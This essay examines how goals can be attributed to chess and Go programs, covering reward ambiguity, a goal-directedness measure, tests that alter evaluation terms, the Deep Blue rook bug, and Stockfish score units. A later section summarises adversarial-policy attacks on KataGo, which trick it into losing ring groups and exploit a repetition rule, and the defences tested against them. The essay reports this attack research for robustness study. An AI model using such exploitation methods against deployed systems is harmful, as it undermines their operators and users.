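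A chess program's moves can be described as those of a perfectly rational agent, a perfectly irrational one or one with no preferences at all. These descriptions predict the same move in every position, so the moves can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that we can't rule out such descriptions by choosing the simplest explanation, even though they seem contrived. The program's code already describes all its moves, so adding that it wants to make exactly those moves takes only a little more code. A description that separates a sensible aim from the program's mistakes has to reproduce the same moves, and may well be longer.

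They concluded that we need assumptions about the agent that we can't get from its behaviour. All the studies above make such assumptions. Carmel and Markovitch allowed only minimax with a weighted sum of known features, and Jacob and colleagues fixed the reward when they modelled chess. The theorem shows that the moves alone could not have led to these studies' conclusions, though it doesn't show that the conclusions are wrong.

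All three descriptions predict the same moves, so Dennett would probably see little to worry about. But they may predict different behavior if someone changed the program. If the program takes defended pawns because it misses the recapture, searching deeper should make it stop. If it wants to make exactly the moves it makes now, it should use the deeper search to keep making them. To find out which description is right, we would have to alter the program, not just observe its moves.

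Assuming that the planner is perfect doesn't help much. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described how to change an agent's reward without changing its best policy. For example, suppose a program that was rewarded only for the result of the game also gets a bonus whenever its lead in material grows and a penalty whenever it shrinks. When the game ends, whatever lead it has left is subtracted from its reward.

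Let Φ(s) be the program's lead in position s, and set it to 0 for finished games. The bonus for going from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole game, each position's Φ is added once and subtracted once, except for the starting position's, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(start). This total is the same for every line of play from that position, so the bonuses don't change the best move. If future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the bonus has to be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus would change the best policy in some environment.

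We therefore can't tell from a perfect player's moves whether it gets a bonus for material. It is easier to tell with a player that has a short horizon. If no game ends within its search, the bonuses add up to the lead at the horizon minus the lead now, so it will choose the line that gives it the largest material lead at the horizon. A program whose evaluation function counts only material does the same. Without the bonus, every line would be worth 0 and the player would have no reason to prefer any of them. We can therefore learn something about a limited player's reward from its mistakes that we couldn't learn from perfect play, but we have to know that its search is limited.

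### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues build on Dennett's intentional stance to propose a measure of how strongly an agent's behaviour supports attributing a goal to it. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares how well we can predict the behaviour from a goal with how well we can predict it by assuming random choice.

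In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. To calculate how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese, we need a model of what a mouse with this goal would do. We don't want to assume that it always succeeds, so we consider every possible rate of success. For each rate, we take the policy that is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid assuming anything more about the mouse.

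Here, each of these policies moves towards the cheese with some probability q, and the one that predicts the mouse best has q = 0.8. We score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to the mouse's actual moves, which is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 for this policy. Predicting left and right with equal probability scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. This would be 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese, and 0 for one that moves at random.

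A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the possible success rates include 0% and a model with q = 0 predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the measure reflects how unlikely the mouse was to succeed or fail by accident. To avoid the cheese every time, the mouse has to respond to where the cheese is. Similarly, a chess program that loses from every winning position has to identify losing moves. We can distinguish such a program from one that tries to win by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

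Even when a player's score has a sign, we have to know what counts as success in the game. In some of Collins and colleagues' games, a player who completes a line loses. Someone who avoids lines in such a game is trying to win, but she would get a negative score under the usual rules.

The measure also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. Suppose a program has ten legal moves, nine of which win, and always plays the same winning move. The best model based on the goal of winning gives each winning move a probability of 1/9, while random choice gives it 1/10. The score is ln(10/9), or about 0.11. If only one of the ten moves won, the score for playing it would be ln 10, or about 2.3. A program's moves in an easily won endgame are therefore weak evidence that winning is its goal.

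If the move the program plays in the easy position is also the only one that leads to the fastest mate, the score for the goal of mating quickly is 2.3. MacDermott and colleagues found something similar in a small grid world. When they enlarged the region that counted as the goal, the best policy became less goal-directed towards the whole region but remained strongly goal-directed towards a narrower goal, because it always headed for the nearest squares. The measure may therefore give a narrower aim a higher score than the aim the programmer gave the program.

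To use the measure, we must decide what the goals can be about. If they can be about the program's own moves, every deterministic program is as goal-directed as possible, because we can say it wants to make exactly the moves it makes. This is the top row of the table of rewards and planners. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by choosing variables that leave the actions out, such as the result of the game. They also point out that a low score may only mean we have left out the variable the agent cares about.

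We also cannot calculate the score from a record of moves alone, because we have to know what other policies would have achieved in the same environment. The rules of a board game provide part of this information, but the results also depend on how the opponent would have replied to moves the program never played.

Even with all of this information, at least one goal about an earlier stage of the game will score as high as winning on this measure, or higher. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a move affects the result only through some intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the result. In chess, this state can be the position after the opponent's reply, assuming that later play depends only on the position. If we score each such position by the program's chance of winning from it, wanting a high score and wanting to win lead to the same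 moves, as they did with a perfect evaluation function.

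## How can an attribution be checked when the program can be opened and altered?

A programmer who has the source code can change a program and see whether its moves change too. Rival attributions that fit the same record of moves often imply different results for such a test.

### Stating the claim and its closest rival

The tester first states the attribution and its closest rival precisely enough to predict moves. She then finds a position where they predict different moves and runs the program there. After that, she alters one thing at a time (a term in the evaluation function, the search depth or the position), first writing down what each attribution predicts.

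We can try this on the remark in Dennett's anecdote that a program likes to bring its queen out early. Our example program uses Shannon's formula and looks one ply ahead. "Likes" and "early" are too vague to test, so we restate the claim as saying that the program prefers moves that take its queen off the starting square within the first eight moves. The closest rival claim is that it prefers moves that increase its lead in mobility. Under both claims, the program should play queen to h5 after each side has opened by moving its king's pawn two squares.

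They disagree once each side has also developed a knight, White's to f3 and Black's to c6. White's knight now stands in the queen's way, so the queen can only go to e2, where it would block a bishop. The tester makes the program choose between that move and bishop to c4.

| White's move | White's legal moves | Black's legal moves | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to e2 | 27 | 31 | −4 | −0.4 |
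| Bishop to c4 | 33 | 31 | +2 | +0.2 |

The program will move the bishop, as the mobility attribution predicts. We can do the sum by hand for a program this simple, but a tester would have to run a real one.

Next the tester returns to the earlier position, where queen to h5 scored +1.3 and knight to f3 scored −0.2, and deletes the mobility term. Material is level and the pawns mirror each other, so both moves now score 0 and the program's tie-breaking rule picks the move. If the rule takes the first move on the list and queen moves come first, the queen will still come out, and she may wrongly count this as evidence for the queen attribution. Reversing the sign of the mobility term is a better test. The scores become −1.3 and +0.2, so a program seeking mobility will move the knight, while one that wants its queen out for its own sake should still move the queen.

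Changing the search depth also tests the mobility attribution. A deeper search credits the queen's 13 moves from h5 only if the queen still has them at the horizon. If the program moves the queen to gain mobility, searching deeper should make the move less attractive whenever Black can drive the queen back to a worse square. If its only aim is to get the queen off its starting square, the prospect of such a retreat should not make the move less attractive.

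If the search samples its lines at random, one run at one depth is not enough to check an attribution. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the tension in Go positions. It repeats its measurements at four search budgets, from 20 to 200 visits, to see whether randomness in the search distorts them.

### Two hundred openings

A single position may be unusual, so the tester could play out 200 different openings twice, once with the mobility term on and once with it off. In an invented example, the queen leaves its starting square within eight moves in 140 openings with the term on and in 30 with it off. That drop, from 70% to 15%, is far too large to attribute to chance if the openings are varied enough to count as separate tests.

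The tester cannot tell from the totals in how many openings the term changed the outcome. If the 30 openings in which the queen comes out without the term are all among the original 140, the term changed the outcome in 110. If they are all among the other 60, it changed the outcome in 170, and in 30 of those it had been keeping the queen at home. The tester therefore needs to record the result for each opening.

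With counts like these, she could conclude that the mobility term causes most of this program's early queen moves, but not that the program wants mobility as an end, because a program that treated mobility as a sign of winning would respond the same way. She would also have 30 early queen moves left to explain. The term may bring out every piece early, so she should count bishop moves as well. As a control, she could delete a different term, such as the one for isolated pawns, to check whether the queen moves become rarer whatever she deletes.

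The designer's remark still has some use, because an opponent who expects an early queen move will be right in 70% of these openings when the term is on.

### Moves that the evaluation did not choose

Some of the 30 might come from an opening book. In the Scandinavian Defence, a standard opening, Black answers the advance of White's king's pawn by offering a pawn exchange and recaptures with the queen on the second move. If the book contains this line, the queen will come out whether the mobility term is on or off, because the program plays book moves without using its evaluation function. The tester can avoid this by switching the book off, and can deal with ties by reordering the move list and rerunning the openings.

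A bug is harder to plan for. In the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov had a winning position when the program, on its 44th move, put a rook on d1 for no apparent reason. Kasparov advanced a pawn and the game was over. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, said in a broadcast carried by UALR Public Radio (2014) that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one.

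Campbell had already told the story to Nate Silver for his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. As Andy Boyd of the University of Houston retells it, Silver argued that the move shook Kasparov's confidence and convinced him that it "must be a sign of superior intelligence". If so, Kasparov took the intentional stance towards a move that had no purpose, and he could not have discovered this from the board. The engineers could look inside the program, and according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, they had fixed the bug by the second game. A tester could have checked the explanation by running the repaired program on the same position and seeing whether it played a delaying move.

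The evidence for a bug is fairly good. Campbell helped build the machine, was at the match and gave his account at least twice, though some 15 years afterwards. The details are less certain. *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue’s historic win* reports that the program could not pick a strategic move and chose one at random instead, but in the broadcast Campbell says it dropped a move it was already calculating. *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* adds that the engineers thought they had fixed the bug earlier.

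Other retellings seem to confuse this move with a later one. Klint Finley links it to a grandmaster's praise for "defending while ahead", which can't describe a move in a lost position. TIME links the bug to the move that made Kasparov suspect IBM of cheating. The account of what Kasparov read into the rook move is the weakest part of the story because it rests mainly on Silver's interpretation. Boyd says we will never fully understand how it affected Kasparov's play.

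### Terms that do the same work

Programmers rarely write evaluation terms that are independent of one another. Suppose the program also gets 0.3 for each black pawn that White's pieces attack. The queen attacks three pawns from h5, and the knight attacks one from f3.

| Terms in use | Queen to h5 | Knight to f3 | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility and attacks | +2.2 | +0.1 | Queen to h5 |
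| Mobility only | +1.3 | −0.2 | Queen to h5 |
| Attacks only | +0.9 | +0.3 | Queen to h5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Depends on the tie-break |

If two terms in an evaluation function are each enough to bring the queen out, deleting them one at a time will not change the move. A tester may conclude that neither term matters. She has to delete both together to discover the mistake, but a function with dozens of terms has too many combinations to test them all.

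After removing the mobility term, the tester should keep the remaining weights fixed. Otherwise a programmer may adjust them to restore the program's strength, and a program that learns, like Samuel's, may do this by itself. The weight on attacks may then rise until the queen comes out as often as before. The two programs being compared then differ in several respects, so the tester can't credit the result to the missing term.

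Many current programs have no terms like "+ 0.1ΔM" to delete. The Stockfish 18 announcement describes a neural network whose inputs include which pieces are under threat. Removing an input from a trained network doesn't remove a preference the way deleting a term does, because later layers may work out the same information from other inputs. A tester would have to change the network's internal activations instead, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

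### A score that changes its meaning

Comparing the scores a program reports, as well as its moves, can mislead because the unit may change between versions. Until late 2022, a Stockfish score of +1 meant an advantage worth about one pawn. Since version 15.1, it has meant a 50% chance of a win, according to the developers' Stockfish FAQ. The developers dropped the old unit because the engine had become very strong and its network's evaluation depended much less on material. A score of 0 means that a win and a loss are equally likely, though the game will almost certainly be a draw.

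The change was small. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces the programmer's note, which describes a conversion of the program's internal value into the number it displays. The conversion alone would not change any moves. But if an old version showed +1.3 for a position and the new one showed +1.0, a tester might mistakenly think that the new version liked the position less. Someone who compared only the descriptions of the two units might also say, mistakenly, that Stockfish had stopped wanting pawns and started wanting to win.

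Even the new unit has a fixed meaning only under certain conditions. A contributor to the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* (2023) reports that the developers matched +1 to a 50% chance of winning at move 32, in test games at one particular speed. The chess website Lichess uses another formula. According to the forum question *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, it turns a score into a winning percentage with

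Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1),

where c is the score in hundredths of a pawn. For a score of +1 this gives 59%, whereas Stockfish's own reading is a 50% chance of winning and nearly a 50% chance of drawing.

According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, chess programs can rescale their scores in any way that keeps the ranking of moves the same. A tester should therefore rely on the program's moves or read its internal values before any conversion.

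### Lines that the search discarded

A program's search may discard a certain kind of move before evaluating its consequences. If the program never plays such moves, people may therefore be wrong to infer that it doesn't want what the moves would achieve. Alpha-beta can't discard the best move at a given depth, but the riskier shortcuts in working engines can.

A three-ply search that examines every line will find the queen sacrifice on h7 described earlier, which forces mate. But suppose the programmer has saved time by making the search discard any line in which the program is more than three pawns down after the opponent's reply. The sacrifice wins a pawn and loses a queen, leaving White eight pawns down, so the search drops the line one ply before the mate. A spectator who knew about the mate might say that the program was too fond of its queen.

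The tester could check this by lowering the queen's weight from 9 to 3. White would then be only 2 down after the sacrifice, so the shortcut would keep the line, and the program would find the mate and sacrifice its queen. If she then restores the weight to 9 and switches off the shortcut, the program also plays the sacrifice, because checkmate outweighs any amount of material. The weight mattered only because the shortcut used it, so the first test does not prove that the program had valued its queen too highly. She could also set up the position after Black's king has taken the queen. If the program gives mate at once, it did not lack a desire to win.

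### Why KataGo lost games it expected to win

The attacks on KataGo are a good test of the difference between a wrong estimate and a different aim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network but not see its weights. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, a setting they judged much stronger than the best human players. The adversary played Go badly and lost to human amateurs.

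The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing it. A spectator who saw only the moves might think that KataGo cared more about keeping its stones connected than about winning. The rival attribution is that KataGo was trying to win and misjudged the ring's safety.

KataGo's own estimates support the rival explanation. In most of these games, it put its chance of winning above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture, and then the estimate fell to near zero. If KataGo had been sacrificing the game for another goal, this estimate should still have been accurate, because training adjusts the value head to predict the result whatever the purpose of the moves.

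More search also lowered the adversary's success rate, to 82% when KataGo searched a million visits per move and to 72% at ten million, though Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each setting. More search helps a program correct a misjudgement. If KataGo had been aiming for rings, more search should have made it better at getting them, but not particularly more likely to win.

Small changes to the position point to the same fault. A contributor to the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* reports that KataGo goes wrong when a group surrounding other stones forms a closed ring, but handles very similar positions where the group doesn't. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few components differed strongly at layer 26.

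Finally, from December 2022, KataGo's developers altered its training by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where such an attack was under way. The goal of those games was still to win. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network trained this way that searched only 32 visits per move. KataGo's added reward for points can't explain the earlier losses either, since when KataGo lost a huge group it lost points as well as the game.

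The moves are still consistent with KataGo wanting a high estimate, which it gets until just before the end. But this interpretation must also assume that the estimate was mistaken to explain why KataGo lost the games.

### Defences against the attacks

Wang and colleagues kept training their adversary against the improved KataGo, and the adversary recovered to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own programme of extra training positions, which had grown in the meantime. For the second, they trained the attacker and the defender alternately over nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

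| Defence | Games won by an adversary trained against it, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Extra training positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they covered, but gave only partial protection against new variants. One new adversary beat the defender from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, so the networks had evidently not learned the general idea of a ring that people learn. The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design, which some had suspected, did not cause the weakness.

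Another new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network, at 512 visits, by inducing KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. When KataGo's developer changed the repetition rule in the input, the network's predictions stayed the same. They therefore didn't take into account the rule that made giving up the stones a mistake, which is a simpler explanation than generosity.

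*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Starting from positions in which a ring had already formed, the original adversary beat an ordinary network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91%. The mixed network's error in judging which stones would survive also fell, from 2.58 to 1.07. We would expect this if misjudgement causes the losses. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and new adversaries had broken the earlier defences.

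These results apply to particular networks. Volunteers are still training KataGo, and its update log lists another very strong network in April 2026, so anyone who claims that KataGo misjudges something needs to specify which network they mean.

### Does KataGo avoid desperate risks?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him saying that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks". Nobody seems to have tested this attribution, and KataGo's published utility suggests a way to do so.

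At the start of the third game, KataGo was an estimated 18.5 points behind, with about a 1% chance of winning. Suppose it had two options. A safe move wins 1% of the time by half a point and otherwise loses by 18.5. A gamble wins 2% of the time by half a point and otherwise loses by 40. The score term in KataGo's utility rewards points near the margin KataGo expects. With the term's weight c at 0.4, as before, the safe move is worth −0.98 and the gamble −1.17. With c at 0, they are worth −0.98 and −0.96. KataGo would therefore choose the safe move with the score term and the gamble without it.

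The closest rival explanation for KataGo's caution is that its search assumes the opponent will find the right reply. If the search gives the gamble no better chance of winning than the safe move, KataGo will have no reason to gamble even with c at 0. A tester could take positions from Shin's games in which KataGo was behind, set c to 0 and see whether it starts to take risks. If it doesn't, she could have the search take the opponent's replies from a network trained to imitate human players, who sometimes make mistakes. If KataGo then gambled, its earlier caution would have come from what it assumed about Shin rather than from a dislike of risk. Wang and colleagues made a similar change for their adversary, whose search took the opponent's moves from KataGo's network.
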